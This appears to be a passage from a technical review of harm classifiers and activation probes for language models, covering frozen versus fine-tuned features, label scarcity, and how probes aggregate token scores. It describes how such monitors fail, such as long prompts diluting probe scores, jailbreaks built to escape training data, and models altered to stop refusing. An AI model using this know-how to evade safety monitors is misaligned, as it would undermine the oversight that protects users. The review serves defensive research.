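*To Tune or Not to Tune?* (Peters, Ruder and Smith, 2019) compared freezing and fine-tuning two pretrained language networks, ELMo and BERT, on seven tasks, and neither method was better for both networks. ELMo did better frozen on six tasks, by up to 3.3 points. BERT did at least as well fine-tuned as frozen on all seven. Its biggest gains from fine-tuning were 6.7 points on recognising paraphrases and 4.2 points on one test of rating sentence similarity.

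Peters and colleagues attribute this to how closely pretraining resembled the task. BERT's pretraining included judging whether one sentence follows another, which is close to comparing two sentences, while ELMo's involved only predicting words. They acknowledge that the reason could also be that BERT can relate every word in one sentence to every word in the other, whereas ELMo reads words in sequence. The study can't separate the two explanations because it tested only two networks. On sentiment, the only task that involved classifying a single text, choosing between freezing and training the whole network changed the score by at most 0.6 points for either network.

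Their frozen networks also had much more than a linear classifier on top. For recognising names in news text, ELMo's frozen features scored 91.9 out of 100 with a simple output layer and 95.5 with an additional recurrent network, about the same as the best fine-tuned version. A frozen network may therefore score poorly because of the classifier on top rather than its features.

In *Fine-Tuning Without Gradients?*, Uddin, Farazi and colleagues (2026) tested classifiers built on a frozen RoBERTa-large, a network pretrained to fill in missing words, on 17 text classification datasets. Their simplest classifier was logistic regression on the last layer. A richer one placed each text in 16 fill-in-the-blank sentences, such as the text followed by "It was" and a blank, and used the activations at the blank from 12 layers. Their full method used similar inputs, added the network's guesses for the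 missing word, and selected among 113 candidate classifiers.

| Method | 11 development datasets, 512 labels | 11 development datasets, 8,192 labels | 6 held-out datasets, 512 labels | 6 held-out datasets, 8,192 labels |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Logistic regression, last layer | 87.2% | 91.3% | 63.0% | 69.5% |
| Logistic regression, many layers and sentences | 92.5% | 94.1% | 67.4% | 72.2% |
| Full method | 93.8% | 95.0% | 70.7% | 73.9% |
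| Fine-tuning | 93.2% | 94.7% | 70.2% | 74.3% |

Uddin and colleagues designed their method while looking at results on the development datasets, so the held-out datasets are the fairer test. On those, the full method was about level with fine-tuning, while logistic regression on the last layer trailed by five to seven points. The frozen network therefore already contained much of what fine-tuning seems to add, but a linear classifier on one layer did not recover it. The full method needs 17 passes through the network for every text, which removes much of the reason for freezing it. A form of fine-tuning that also used a fill-in-the-blank sentence did best on the held-out datasets, beating the full method by 1.3 points when both had 8,192 labels.

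In the same study, an earlier version of the method did not show the advantage that Kumar and colleagues found on shifted data. When the networks were trained with 512 labels on each of six sentiment datasets and tested on reviews from other sources, the frozen network averaged 90.2% and the fine-tuned one 91.1%. The shift from one set of reviews to another may be too mild for the advantage to appear. *Understanding Linear Probing then Fine-tuning Language Models from NTK Perspective* (2024) offers some support for the distortion account in text. Training the head before fine-tuning made language models more accurate on shifted text than ordinary fine-tuning did, and it generally changed their features less.

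Developers of large language models often avoid full fine-tuning by using LoRA, which keeps the original weights and trains small matrices added to them. *Fine-Tuning Causal LLMs for Text Classification* (2025) reports that a three-billion-parameter Llama model adapted this way beat Claude Opus 4.6, prompted with five examples, by 3.7 and 3.3 points on two datasets. This result supports training on labels over prompting, but it doesn't show whether freezing the network is better. LoRA also changes the features, and in Uddin and colleagues' tests its accuracy was close to that of full fine-tuning when labels were plentiful.

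*LLM Safety From Within* (Jiao, Liu and colleagues, 2026) presents SIREN, a classifier that detects harm in both users' prompts and models' responses. It uses linear probes to find informative features in many layers of a frozen language model, then combines the layers with learned weights. Jiao and colleagues report that SIREN beat the best open-source guard models, which are language models trained to detect harmful text, and generalised better to unseen test sets, with 250 times fewer trainable parameters. This fits Uddin and colleagues' finding that several layers contain more usable evidence than the last one. But guard models differ in their training data as well as their design, so the comparison does not show that freezing the network caused the improvement.

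### Flaws that pretraining leaves behind

Freezing a pretrained network preserves its bad features as well as its good ones. In *The Clever Hans Effect in Unsupervised Learning*, Kauffmann, Dippel and colleagues (2024) looked for bad features in networks pretrained on images without task labels. The title refers to a horse that seemed to do arithmetic but was reacting to its questioner's body language.

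The medical example used features from PubMedCLIP, a network pretrained on medical images and their captions. A classifier on these features distinguished chest X-rays of COVID-19 patients from others with 88.6% accuracy, averaged over the two classes. But the X-rays came from two collections, and the classifier made no errors on the one that contained only patients without COVID-19. On the other, its accuracy was 75.2%, and it flagged 40% of the patients without the disease.

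To find out why, Kauffmann and colleagues traced the similarity between two images' representations back to the parts of the images that produced it. PubMedCLIP represented pairs of COVID-19 X-rays as similar because both images had text printed on them. However, the 40% is only 10 of 25 test images, and the labelled data also encouraged a shortcut because every COVID-19 image came from the second collection, while 94% of the other training images came from the first. An end-to-end classifier might have made the same mistake, but the study doesn't report that comparison for the X-rays.

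The paper does compare frozen and end-to-end networks on everyday photographs. CLIP, the general-purpose network that PubMedCLIP is based on, represented two garbage trucks as similar partly because of a logo in the corner of each picture. When the researchers added the logo to every truck picture, the accuracy of a linear classifier on CLIP's features fell from 85.0% to 80.5%, while that of an end-to-end network fell only from 83.8% to 83.2%. Two other pretrained networks, SimCLR and Barlow Twins, did not rely on the logo, but they relied more on the people in fishing photographs than on the fish. On pictures that all contained people, their accuracy fell by 3.6 and 7.5 points, compared with 2.0 for the end-to-end network.

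The pretraining tasks can explain why the networks rely on these cues. CLIP learns to match pictures with captions, and writing in a picture often helps. SimCLR and Barlow Twins learn to recognise two crops of the same picture, and a person in the middle may be enough to match them. A cue that is useful in pretraining can therefore be irrelevant to the later task, and every classifier built on the same frozen network can end up relying on it.

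Kauffmann and colleagues tested only images, but the concern also applies to language models. Representing a text's style and likely author helps a network predict the next word. A linear classifier can then rely on those features instead of harm itself, as may have happened in Zhou and colleagues' experiment.

### Retraining the last layer on balanced data

A network that relies on an irrelevant cue may still have learned the features it needs for the task. Kirichenko, Izmailov and Wilson (2022), in *Last Layer Re-Training is Sufficient for Robustness to Spurious Correlations*, tested this on pictures that combine a land bird or a water bird with a background of land or water. Bird and background matched in 95% of the training pictures. The trained network was 73.8% accurate on the combination where it did worst. When the background was replaced with plain grey, the same network was 93.7%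 accurate on the bird type where it did worse, close to the 95.5% of a network trained on grey backgrounds. It had learned to recognise the birds but gave too much weight to the background.

Kirichenko and colleagues corrected the weights in three steps:

1. They trained the whole network on the ordinary, unbalanced data.
2. They froze it and discarded the last layer.
3. They fitted logistic regression to its features on a smaller dataset with equal numbers of each combination of label and cue.

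In the table, the worst group is the combination of label and cue on which the classifier was least accurate.

| Task | Irrelevant cue | Worst group, before and after | Average, before and after |
|---|---|---|---|
| Land bird or water bird | Background | 74.9% → 92.9% | 98.1% → 94.2% |
| Blond hair or not | Gender | 46.9% → 88.3% | 95.3% → 91.3% |
| Whether one sentence follows from or contradicts another | Words such as "no" and "never" | 65.9% → 74.7% | 82.8% → 82.1% |
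| Toxic or neutral comment | Mention of a group such as women or Muslims | 55.6% → 70.1% | 92.1% → 87.2% |

Of these tasks, classifying toxic comments is the closest to harm detection. Results for the worst group improved by 14.5 points, but the overall error rate rose from 7.9% to 12.8%. That trade-off may be reasonable if the goal is to treat people more equally, though a service with many harmless users would notice the extra errors.

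This answers only part of the objection. The researchers trained the networks in the table on the task's own labels before freezing them, which encouraged the networks to learn the relevant features. A network that has only been pretrained may lack them. Even with task labels, the method did poorly in one artificial test, where an easy cue matched the label in every training example and the real task was much harder. A developer also has to know the cue in advance to collect balanced examples.

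The fish photographs are an intermediate case. Even when every picture contained a person, classifiers on the SimCLR and Barlow Twins features chose the right one of 16 kinds of fish more than 75% of the time. Those features must contain a lot of information about the fish or their surroundings, so a last layer trained on balanced pictures might recover some of the lost accuracy.

When the flaw is in the network, a developer can sometimes repair it directly. Kauffmann and colleagues removed the parts of an early CLIP layer that responded most to text, and accuracy on trucks with the added logo rose from 80.5% to 85.0%. Such a repair helps every classifier that uses the network, but the developer can no longer read the features from the unmodified model.

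### Choosing for a harm classifier

Scarce labels are a good reason to freeze a pretrained network only if the classifier on top can use the features the task needs. Kumar and colleagues cite an earlier study in which fine-tuning did better than freezing on all 11 image datasets when there were more than 30 examples per class. Uddin and colleagues found that fine-tuning beat logistic regression on the last layer even with 64 training labels, though both methods also used a larger labelled set to choose settings.

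A frozen network works only if its pretraining was close enough to the task for it to have learned the features the task needs. Pretraining that is even closer is not clearly a reason to freeze, since Peters and colleagues found that BERT gained most from fine-tuning on the tasks nearest to its pretraining. A developer building a harm classifier can check whether the frozen features are adequate by comparing a classifier trained on them with a fine-tuned copy of the network trained on the same labels. If the fine-tuned copy does much better on data similar to the training data, that suggests that the frozen features, or the way the classifier uses them, are inadequate.

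The strongest reason to freeze the network is an expected shift in the data. People who write jailbreaks try to produce prompts unlike the training data, so a harm classifier will eventually meet such a shift. The image results suggest that ordinary fine-tuning is the riskiest of the three methods when that happens. A developer who has the compute to run a second network should train its last layer first, then the whole network, and compare the result with the frozen version on data from new sources. If the classifier has to share the deployed model's computation, the network stays frozen, and the developer can only improve the choice of layers, the classifier on top and the balance of the training examples.

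## How many labelled examples does a harm classifier need?

In one study, a linear classifier on a frozen language model learned to separate harmful prompts from harmless ones using about 100 labelled examples of each. But the prompts were plainly worded, and the classifier still missed a fifth of the harmful ones at a threshold that flagged 1% of the harmless ones. Testing a classifier can take far more examples than training it. A developer needs about 3,000 harmless examples to show that a classifier flags fewer than one harmless text in a thousand.

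### Why labels for harm are scarce

Most kinds of harmful text are rare. *A Holistic Approach to Undesired Content Detection in the Real World* (Markov, Zhang and colleagues, 2022) describes a moderation classifier that OpenAI built for its language models. In the paper's sample of user prompts, 0.04% contained self-harm content and 0.017% contained hateful threats. Finding 100 hateful threats at that rate would mean reading about 590,000 random prompts.

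The texts are also hard to collect and share. OpenAI masked personal details in user prompts before labelling them, and could not release its test set of real traffic for privacy and legal reasons. For the worst harms, a realistic example is itself dangerous, because anyone with access to the training set could follow correct instructions for making a nerve agent. Developers often have to pay people to produce examples. The roughly 7,000 exchanges used to test the probe in *Constitutional Classifiers++* came from red-teamers, people who try to break through a model's defences.

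Annotators also disagree about what counts as harm, partly because their social and cultural backgrounds differ. Markov and colleagues found that vague instructions produced inconsistent labels, which made the classifier harder to train, so they held regular sessions to settle borderline cases. Checking the labels was also difficult, because if 99.9% of texts are harmless, an annotator who marks everything as harmless will agree with a perfect auditor 99.9% of the time. For each category, the auditors therefore reviewed ten texts that annotators had marked as harmful and ten that the classifier scored above 50%.

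A label also depends on the policy in force when someone assigned it. Under OpenAI's policy, "I will kill you" counted as violence, although it might be acceptable in a novel. If the company later exempted fiction, people would have to review every such label. Markov and colleagues saw a similar problem across datasets with different definitions, though they did not study a policy change. Their classifier beat Perspective API, Jigsaw's moderation tool, in every comparable category on test data labelled under OpenAI's policy, but lost in four of five categories on comments labelled under Jigsaw's definitions.

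### Finding the rare cases

OpenAI's answer to rarity was active learning, in which the current classifier helps choose the texts that people label next. Each round had three steps:

1. Train a classifier on the labels collected so far and score a large random sample of traffic.
2. Pick some texts at random, some with high scores, and some with scores near 0.5, where the classifier is least certain.
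3. Have people label these texts, and add them to the training data.

To test this, Markov and colleagues started with 6,000 labelled public texts and ran three rounds. In each round, they scored 500,000 texts from OpenAI's traffic and chose about 2,000 of them to label. They then repeated the experiment, choosing the texts at random.

| Category | Share of randomly selected texts | Share of texts selected by active learning |
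|---|---|---|
| Any harmful category | 3.4% | about 40% |
| Sexual content | 1.49% | 25.53% |
| Self-harm | 0.09% | 1.85% |
| Hateful threats | 0.03% | 0.67% |

Two thousand examples chosen by active learning included about 13 hateful threats, compared with fewer than one under random selection. After three rounds, active learning had improved the classifier more than random selection had in every category. The system was meant for both prompts and outputs, and these results do not separate the two.

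Active learning mostly finds harm that resembles what the classifier already detects. The randomly chosen texts reduce this problem somewhat, but they contain very few examples of rare harms. Active learning also needs an initial classifier that works at least a little, and there was hardly any public data on self-harm to train one.

### Why learned features reduce the need

Logistic regression on a frozen network fits only a few thousand parameters, and models with fewer parameters usually need fewer examples. But a common rule of thumb in statistics is to have ten examples of the rarer class per feature, which for 4,096 features is about 41,000 harmful texts. Radford and colleagues used that many features and matched earlier sentiment systems with only a dozen labels, so the small parameter count cannot fully explain why so few labels were enough.

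The number of examples needed also depends on how they are arranged in feature space. If harmful and harmless texts form two tight, distant clusters, a few examples of each are enough to locate the clusters, however many features there are. Without such clusters, a classifier that fits a small training set perfectly may still fail on new texts. When there are fewer examples than features, a linear classifier can almost always fit the training labels perfectly, even if the labels are random.

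Two theorems explain why training without labels might produce helpful clusters. Arora, Khandeparkar and colleagues (2019), in *A Theoretical Analysis of Contrastive Unsupervised Representation Learning*, studied contrastive learning, which trains a network f to give related texts similar vectors. The network receives a text x, a related text x⁺, such as a neighbouring sentence, and a random text x⁻. The penalty is

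−log [ e^(f(x)·f(x⁺)) / (e^(f(x)·f(x⁺)) + e^(f(x)·f(x⁻))) ]

which is small when f(x) matches f(x⁺) much better than f(x⁻). The theorem assumes that every text comes from a hidden class, such as a topic, that x and x⁺ are independent draws from the same class, and that the later task is to tell two of those same classes apart. Let L be the lowest average penalty the network can reach and τ the chance that two randomly chosen classes are the same. For a simple classifier, the average loss over all such tasks is then at most

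(L − τ)/(1 − τ) + a term that shrinks as the unlabelled data grow

This classifier averages the vectors of each class and assigns a new text to the class whose average best matches the text's vector. It needs labels only to estimate the averages.

Arora and colleagues found that a few labels were enough for a coarse distinction, but that finer ones benefited from many more. They used sentences from 3,029 Wikipedia articles and treated each article as a class. With five labelled sentences per article, the classifier picked the right one of two articles 96.9% of the time, compared with 97.7% when it used all the training labels. When the choice was among all 3,029 articles, five labels per article gave 17.0% accuracy, and a linear classifier trained on all the labels reached 38.7%.

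The theorem covers the average over all pairs of classes, so it guarantees little about harm in particular. A question about pesticides and a question about nerve agents may belong to the same hidden class, in which case training does not reward the network for separating them. The paper also gives a counterexample in which a linear classifier could separate two classes perfectly, but their vectors vary widely in an irrelevant direction. That variation raises the contrastive penalty so much that training selects a useless network that maps every input to zero.

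Lee, Lei and colleagues (2020), in *Predicting What You Already Know Helps*, analysed a task closer to predicting text. A network sees one part of an input, X₁, and predicts another part, X₂, with the squared error as its penalty. The best prediction is the average value of X₂ given X₁. Suppose that once we know whether a text is harmful, X₁ gives no further information about X₂. The best prediction is then

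p·a + (1 − p)·b = b + p(a − b)

where p is the probability, given X₁, that the text is harmful, a is the average X₂ of harmful texts, and b is the average X₂ of harmless ones. As p rises from 0 to 1, the prediction moves in a straight line from b to a. If a and b differ, a linear classifier can therefore recover p exactly. The network has learned to estimate harm without any harm labels, because under this assumption nothing else in X₁ helps to predict X₂. With k classes and n labels, the remaining error is of order k/n, so the number of labels needed depends on the number of classes, however large the network is.

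Lee and colleagues say that this assumption rarely holds in practice, and it clearly fails for harm. If the first half of a harmful text is about poison, the second half is probably about poison as well. Their more general theorem therefore allows for m values of a hidden variable such as the topic, and for some dependence that remains even when both the label and the topic are known. If the classifier uses only the km most important directions in the representation, the error is at most of order

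km/n + (ε₁² + ε₂²)/β²

- ε₁ measures the dependence that remains between X₁ and X₂.
- ε₂ measures how far the network is from the best possible predictor.
- β measures how strongly X₂ reflects the label and the topic.

With two classes and 500 topics, km is 1,000. More labels reduce only the first term. A developer has to change the network to reduce the rest, and Lee and colleagues suggest that fine-tuning may be necessary once labels are plentiful. An image experiment by Arora and colleagues fits this. Their contrastive features beat a network trained on labels by almost four points at choosing among 100 categories when only a tenth of the labels were used, but with all the labels the features scored about 37% and the network about 70%.

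Neither theorem covers next-word prediction as language models do it. The theorem of Saunshi and colleagues does, but it concerns the best linear classifier that exists for the features, not the number of labels needed to find it. The number of labels a harm classifier needs therefore has to come from experiments.

### One hundred prompts per class

Llorente-Saguer (2026), in *Harmful Intent as a Geometrically Recoverable Feature of LLM Residual Streams*, tested small training sets on 12 language models with 0.5 to 1.3 billion parameters. They came from four families, each in three versions: a base model, a model trained to follow instructions, and an "abliterated" model, altered to stop it refusing requests. The study concerns prompts only. For each feature at a chosen layer, the classifier used the highest value across the prompt's tokens. The simplest method then computed

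w = (average of the harmful prompts − average of the harmless prompts), scaled to length 1

and scored each new prompt x by w·x. A second method started from this w and adjusted it so that harmful prompts scored above harmless ones in as many pairs as possible.

Both methods used 100 harmful prompts from AdvBench, a set of direct requests for harmful help, and 100 harmless ones from Alpaca, a set of everyday instructions. They used another 50 of each to choose the layer. The test had 670 harmful and 750 harmless prompts.

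| Classifier | AUROC | Recall at a 1% false positive rate |
|---|---|---|
| Difference between averages (mean of 12 models) | 0.975 | 70.6% |
| Adjusted direction (mean of 12 models) | 0.982 | 79.7% |
| ShieldGemma, a separate classifier with 9 billion parameters | 0.939 | 30.4% |

The smallest models have 896 features, so a classifier would have needed almost 9,000 harmful prompts by the rule of thumb. The difference between averages stopped improving at about 50 prompts per class. The adjusted direction was still improving at 100, the largest number tried, so more labels might well have helped it. It had room to improve, since WildGuard, a separate classifier with 7 billion parameters and its own large training set, caught 99.6% of the harmful prompts.

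More prompts from the same source may not close that gap. With Alpaca as the harmless set, the adjusted direction detected 86.7% of new AdvBench prompts but only 59.6% of prompts from HarmBench, which was not used in training. Recall also depends on how the classifier reads the activations. On the four instruction-following models, using only the activations at the last token of a prompt in chat format raised average recall from 81.3% to 90.8% with the same number of labels.

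The sources also differed in ways unrelated to harm. Every AdvBench prompt ended with a full stop and almost no Alpaca prompt did, so punctuation alone gave an AUROC above 0.99 until Llorente-Saguer removed it. Subtler differences in style may remain. All the test prompts were single English messages without adversarial wording, so the figure of 100 examples is weak evidence of how many a developer would need to catch jailbreaks.

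Like McKenzie and colleagues' probe, ShieldGemma had a high AUROC but low recall at a 1% false positive rate, missing about 70% of the harmful prompts. The main cause was 250 harmless prompts from XSTest that resemble harmful requests, such as questions about how to kill a computer process. When the harmless prompts were everyday ones from Alpaca, ShieldGemma caught 80% to 95% of the harmful prompts, depending on their source, but it caught only 15% to 31% when they were from XSTest. A few harmless prompts with very high scores are enough to raise the threshold, but they barely change AUROC, which averages over all the prompts.

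### Substitutes for human labels

A developer without enough real examples can have a language model write some. OpenAI did this with GPT-3 to train its first self-harm classifier. A template might specify a forum post by a teenager about a friend that includes an unrelated word such as "camera" and avoids the phrase "self-harm". The random details kept the texts from being too similar.

Markov and colleagues also measured what synthetic and real data each added. The table gives the area under the precision-recall curve on OpenAI's traffic.

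| Training data | Hate | Self-harm | Graphic violence |
|---|---|---|---|
| About 90,000 public texts | 0.417 | 0.063 | 0.165 |
| The same plus 69,000 curated synthetic texts | 0.551 | 0.086 | 0.093 |
| Both plus 60,000 labelled texts from real traffic | 0.843 | 0.621 | 0.443 |

The synthetic texts were meant mainly to reduce unfair hate predictions, and they helped most there. Labelled traffic helped far more in all three categories. In another test, the researchers generated twice as many synthetic texts as they had real ones and assumed each was harmful if its prompt had asked for harm. Adding these texts made the classifier worse, probably because many of the labels were wrong.

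Unlabelled traffic was a better substitute for labelled traffic. The network learned from 100,000 unlabelled texts to represent public texts and real traffic in similar ways. This raised the self-harm score from 0.063 to 0.281 when the only labels came from public texts. This training added almost nothing once labelled traffic was available.

These results date from 2022, and language models now write much better text. The classifiers in *Constitutional Classifiers++*, which judge whole exchanges, learn from synthetic data based on a "constitution", a written policy on chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. A developer who changes the policy can generate new examples instead of asking people to relabel old ones. But a classifier may learn the style of the synthetic text instead of the harm, and the paper suggests that data closer to real traffic could produce better classifiers.

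Their linear probe stopped improving after training on about a quarter of this dataset. A probe with few parameters gains less from extra examples than a whole network does. But the synthetic dataset was large, so this result does not mean that a few hundred exchanges would have been enough.

A stronger classifier, fine-tuned from the language model Claude Sonnet 4, labelled the probe's training data with probabilities such as 0.7 (soft labels) instead of 0 or 1 (hard labels). The training loss is still cross-entropy, with these probabilities as targets, so the probe learns to reproduce the stronger classifier's uncertainty as well as its classifications, including its mistakes. Training on the hard labels from the synthetic data worked about equally well. Both kinds of label derive from a written policy, so their similar performance does not show that either matches careful human judgement.

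A developer could also try to avoid needing harmful examples by modelling harmless text and flagging whatever looks unusual. Llorente-Saguer tried two simple detectors that do this. One measured the angle between a prompt's activations and the average of the harmless prompts. The other measured where a prompt lay along the direction in which harmless prompts vary most. In every model, both had an AUROC below 0.78 and caught fewer than 5% of harmful prompts at a 1% false positive rate. The evaluation favoured these detectors by reversing a detector's scores whenever that improved the AUROC.

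Unusual prompts are often harmless, and a detector that looks for them can miss harmful prompts that look ordinary. The direction that separates harmful from harmless prompts was almost perpendicular (82° on average) to the main direction of variation among harmless prompts, so a prompt's position along the latter is a poor indicator of harm. More refined detectors might do better, but these results suggest that even 50 harmful examples help a great deal.

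### Testing can take more labels than training

Suppose a classifier has a true false positive rate of r. The chance that it flags none of n independent harmless examples is (1 − r)ⁿ, or about e^(−rn) when r is small. This chance falls to 5% when rn = −ln 0.05, which is almost exactly 3. If a test with n harmless examples produces no false alarms, the developer can therefore be 95% confident that the rate is below about 3/n. Each false alarm raises the limit:

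| False alarms in the test | 95% upper limit on the rate | Harmless examples needed for a limit of 0.1% |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 3.0/n | 3,000 |
| 1 | 4.7/n | 4,700 |
| 2 | 6.3/n | 6,300 |
| 5 | 10.5/n | 10,500 |

The calculation assumes that the examples resemble real traffic and that the developer fixed the threshold before testing. The second assumption matters because a developer could otherwise get zero false alarms by raising the threshold until no harmless test example exceeds it.

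By this standard, Llorente-Saguer's test set is too small to support a claim about a 0.1% false positive rate. Even with no false positives, its 750 harmless prompts would give an upper limit of 0.4% on that rate. The recall figures at a 1% false positive rate depend on the seven or eight harmless prompts with the highest scores.

Harmless examples are plentiful because nearly every text in a random sample of traffic is harmless. People don't have to read them all to estimate a classifier's false positive rate, since only a flagged text can be a false alarm. If a classifier flags 0.1% of 100,000 texts, people need to check only 100. The complete system in *Constitutional Classifiers++* flagged 0.05% of real traffic over a month, so its false positive rate on that traffic was at most about 0.05%.

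Recall is harder to measure, because the harmful texts that a classifier misses are scattered among everything it did not flag. A measured recall of 80% has a margin of error of about three percentage points if the test set contains 670 harmful prompts, and about eight if it contains 100, the size of the smallest harmful set in that study. At the rate OpenAI observed, developers would have to read almost four million randomly chosen prompts to find 670 hateful threats. Active learning would find them faster, but it favours texts that the current classifier already scores highly, so a test set built this way would make recall look too high. Developers therefore usually measure recall on published collections or on attacks by red-teamers, although real attackers may write quite different prompts.

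## How does a probe turn a model's activations into a verdict on its output?

A language model computes activations for every token, but a company needs a single decision on whether to let the model continue each exchange. To produce that decision, a probe reads the activations at chosen layers, turns each token's activations into a score, combines the scores, and compares the result with a threshold. How it combines the scores matters most in long texts, where the harmful passage may be a tiny part of the whole. Kramár and colleagues found that on prompts that averaged more than 900,000 tokens, a probe that averaged over all tokens missed 99% of requests for help with cyberattacks, while one that looked for the highest-scoring run of ten tokens missed 3%.

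### From activations to token scores

Suppose a user asks how to make a toxic gas, disguises the request as a riddle, and the model starts to answer. To build a probe that detects such answers, a designer first decides which layers' activations it will read. Kramár and colleagues, who studied only prompts, read one layer halfway through Gemini 2.5 Flash. The probe in *Constitutional Classifiers++*, which classifies whole exchanges, reads all the layers of Claude Sonnet 4 and joins their vectors end to end. In a model with 32 layers and 4,096 values per layer, joining the vectors would give 131,072 features per token.

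A linear probe then computes a score for token t from its features x_t:

z_t = w·x_t + b

This score, called a logit, is the input to the sigmoid. Each activation can carry information from all the earlier text, so a harmless-looking word in the answer can get a high score because of the riddle before it, even though the probe processes one token at a time.

Reading more layers clearly helped in *Constitutional Classifiers++*. The researchers tested probes on their red-team exchanges, cut to at most 20,000 tokens. They set each probe's threshold to refuse 0.1% of conversations from WildChat, a public collection of real chats. About 1.4% of attacks succeeded against the probe that read all layers, and probes that read fewer layers did consistently worse. Reading more layers also makes training more awkward. Kramár and colleagues could store one layer's activations on disk and reuse them for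 every new probe design, whereas the Anthropic researchers found it faster to recompute theirs during training.

A probe's performance also depends on which vector it reads within a layer. A layer has an attention part, which brings in information from earlier tokens, and a feed-forward part, which processes each token separately. Both add their outputs to a running total called the residual stream, which most probes read. *Segment-Level Coherence for Robust Harmful Intent Probing in LLMs* (He, Sel and colleagues, 2026) compared probes on the attention output, the feed-forward output and the residual stream in models from the Llama, Qwen and Gemma families. For chemical weapons, the feed-forward output beat the residual stream by 7 to 12 points on a modified AUROC that emphasises low false positive rates. For biological weapons, the attention output was best in two models and the feed-forward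 output in the third, with leads of only 1.5 to 3.6 points. A developer therefore has to test each option for the specific model and harm.

### Combining the scores

For a text of n tokens, researchers have combined the token scores in several ways:

- **Mean:** (z₁ + … + z_n)/n.
- **Maximum:** the highest z_t.
- **Rolling mean:** the average over the last M tokens, z̄_t = (z_t + z_{t−1} + … + z_{t−M+1})/M. The final score is the highest z̄_t.
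- **Exponential moving average:** e_t = αz_t + (1 − α)e_{t−1}, where α is between 0 and 1. The final score is the highest e_t. A small α gives the average a long memory.
- **Softmax weighting:** Σ a_t z_t, with weights a_t = e^(z_t) / Σ_j e^(z_j). Tokens with high scores count for much more.
- **Attention weighting:** the same sum, with weights a_t = e^(m_t) / Σ_j e^(m_j). Here m_t is a second learned score, so a token's importance can differ from how harmful it looks.

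Two made-up texts of 1,000 tokens show how these methods differ. In the first, 16 consecutive tokens score +6 and the other 984 score −2, as might happen if a long, otherwise harmless answer included a short piece of dangerous advice. In the second, one token scores +10 and the other 999 score −2, as might happen if a harmless text mentioned a nerve agent once. With a threshold of 0, a good method should flag the first text and pass the second.

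| Method | Harmful passage of 16 tokens | One alarming token |
|---|---|---|
| Mean | −1.87 | −1.99 |
| Maximum | +6 | +10 |
| Best 16-token window | +6 | −1.25 |
| Exponential moving average, α = 0.5 | +6.0 | +4.0 |
| Exponential moving average, α = 0.1 | +4.5 | −0.8 |
| Softmax weighting | +5.8 | +9.9 |

The mean misses the harmful passage because 984 harmless tokens outweigh it. The maximum and softmax weighting catch the passage but also flag the single word. Only the 16-token window and the slower moving average classify both texts correctly. Smoothing can still fail, though. A single token scoring more than +30 would push the window's average above 0, and a harmful passage of three tokens at +6 would be too short to do so.

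When a probe runs during generation, it can produce a verdict after every token. This makes a harmful passage easier to detect from the mean if it comes at the start of the answer. If the first 16 tokens each score +6, the running mean at that point is +6, and the company can stop the answer there. A harmful passage near the end of a long answer still barely changes the mean.

A probe can update its verdict at each new token with little memory or computation. A moving average requires it to store only one number between tokens, while a rolling mean requires the last M scores. *Constitutional Classifiers++* gives this as its reason for training with 16-token windows but switching to the moving average when the probe is in use. Kramár and colleagues show that a probe with attention weighting can also avoid going back over the whole text for each new token. It keeps running totals of the weights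 and of the weighted scores, and divides the second total by the first.

### What happens on very long prompts

Kramár and colleagues trained probes on about 3,200 examples, none very long. They built long test prompts by filling Gemini's context with public code and placing a harmful request at the start, at the end, or just before the last block of code. In all but the linear probes, a small network first turned each token's activations into a shorter vector y_t. A probe could have several "heads", each with its own learned weights v_h and its own way of selecting tokens.

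Their attention probe computed a weighted average for each head and added up the heads. The MultiMax probe replaced each average with the single highest value:

MultiMax score = Σ_h max_t (v_h·y_t)

Different heads can pick different tokens. The rolling-mean attention probe took an attention-weighted average within every window of ten tokens and kept the highest average. Kramár and colleagues also trained the rolling-mean probe as usual but used the MultiMax rule at test time.

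| Probe | Long attacks missed | Harmless long prompts flagged | Weighted error, all tests |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linear, mean | 99.1% | 0.5% | 6.2% |
| Linear, moving average with α = 0.5 | 1.7% | 13.6% | 8.6% |
| Attention | 87.9% | 0.0% | 3.5% |
| MultiMax | 0.4% | 7.8% | 5.4% |
| Rolling-mean attention | 3.0% | 1.2% | 2.6% |
| Rolling-mean attention, MultiMax rule at test time | 1.7% | 1.9% | 2.5% |
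| Attention, with long prompts in training | 1.3% | 1.2% | 2.4% |

In the paper's results, the attention probe flagged no harmless long prompts and missed 88% of the attacks. This is the opposite of the problem that one passage in the paper says MultiMax remedies, which is attention probes flagging too much on long inputs. Dilution, which the paper also mentions, explains the results better. In the example above, softmax weighting gave the 16-token passage a score of +5.8 among 1,000 tokens. In a text of 900,000 tokens, the same passage would score −1.6, because each harmless token has a tiny weight but there are far more of them.

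Taking the maximum token score avoids dilution, but it makes false alarms more likely on long texts. If each harmless token independently has a one in ten million chance of scoring above the threshold, the chance of a false alarm is 0.01% for a text of 1,000 tokens and 9% for a text of 900,000. A threshold that works on short prompts can therefore be too low for long ones, and Kramár and colleagues set their thresholds using only short validation prompts. A MultiMax probe with 20 heads caught every long attack but also flagged 82% of harmless long prompts.

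The rolling-mean attention probe was a better compromise, though the differences among the best designs are too small to rank them. Removing overlaps with the training data left 436 long attacks, so one percentage point is at most about four prompts. The researchers found no statistically significant difference between the two rolling-mean versions.

The last row of the table shows that the attention design can handle long prompts if it is trained on them. Training on long prompts was 22 times as expensive, because the activations for prompts of up to a million tokens do not fit in the processors' memory. A better way of combining scores achieved nearly the same result with only short training examples. A design that handles long prompts well may still fail on other changes that occur after deployment.

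The threshold also reflects a judgement about how much each kind of error matters. Kramár and colleagues chose it to minimise a weighted error in which a false alarm on ordinary traffic counted 50, a missed attack 5, and a false alarm on a harmless cybersecurity question 2. Under an earlier weighting, which counted a missed attack as 1, the rolling-mean probe flagged 0.2% of short harmless coding prompts instead of 0.7%, but it missed 17% of short attacks instead of 9%. Two companies using the same probe design could therefore get very different error rates if they weighted errors differently.

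### Training on whole exchanges

A probe that runs during generation has to score unfinished text, but its training labels usually cover complete exchanges. Suppose two exchanges open with the same harmless paragraph, and only one then gives dangerous instructions. If training applies each exchange's label to all of its tokens, the paragraph is labeled harmful in one exchange and harmless in the other. Ordinary cross-entropy is then lowest when the probe gives this harmless paragraph a 0.5 probability of being harmful.

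The training method in *Constitutional Classifiers++* deals with this in two steps:

1. It averages the logits over a sliding window of M = 16 tokens, which gives a smoothed logit z̄_t at each position.
2. It computes the cross-entropy between the exchange's label y and sigmoid(z̄_t) at each position, then takes a weighted sum:

loss = Σ_t a_t · CE(y, sigmoid(z̄_t)), with a_t = e^(z̄_t/τ) / Σ_j e^(z̄_j/τ)

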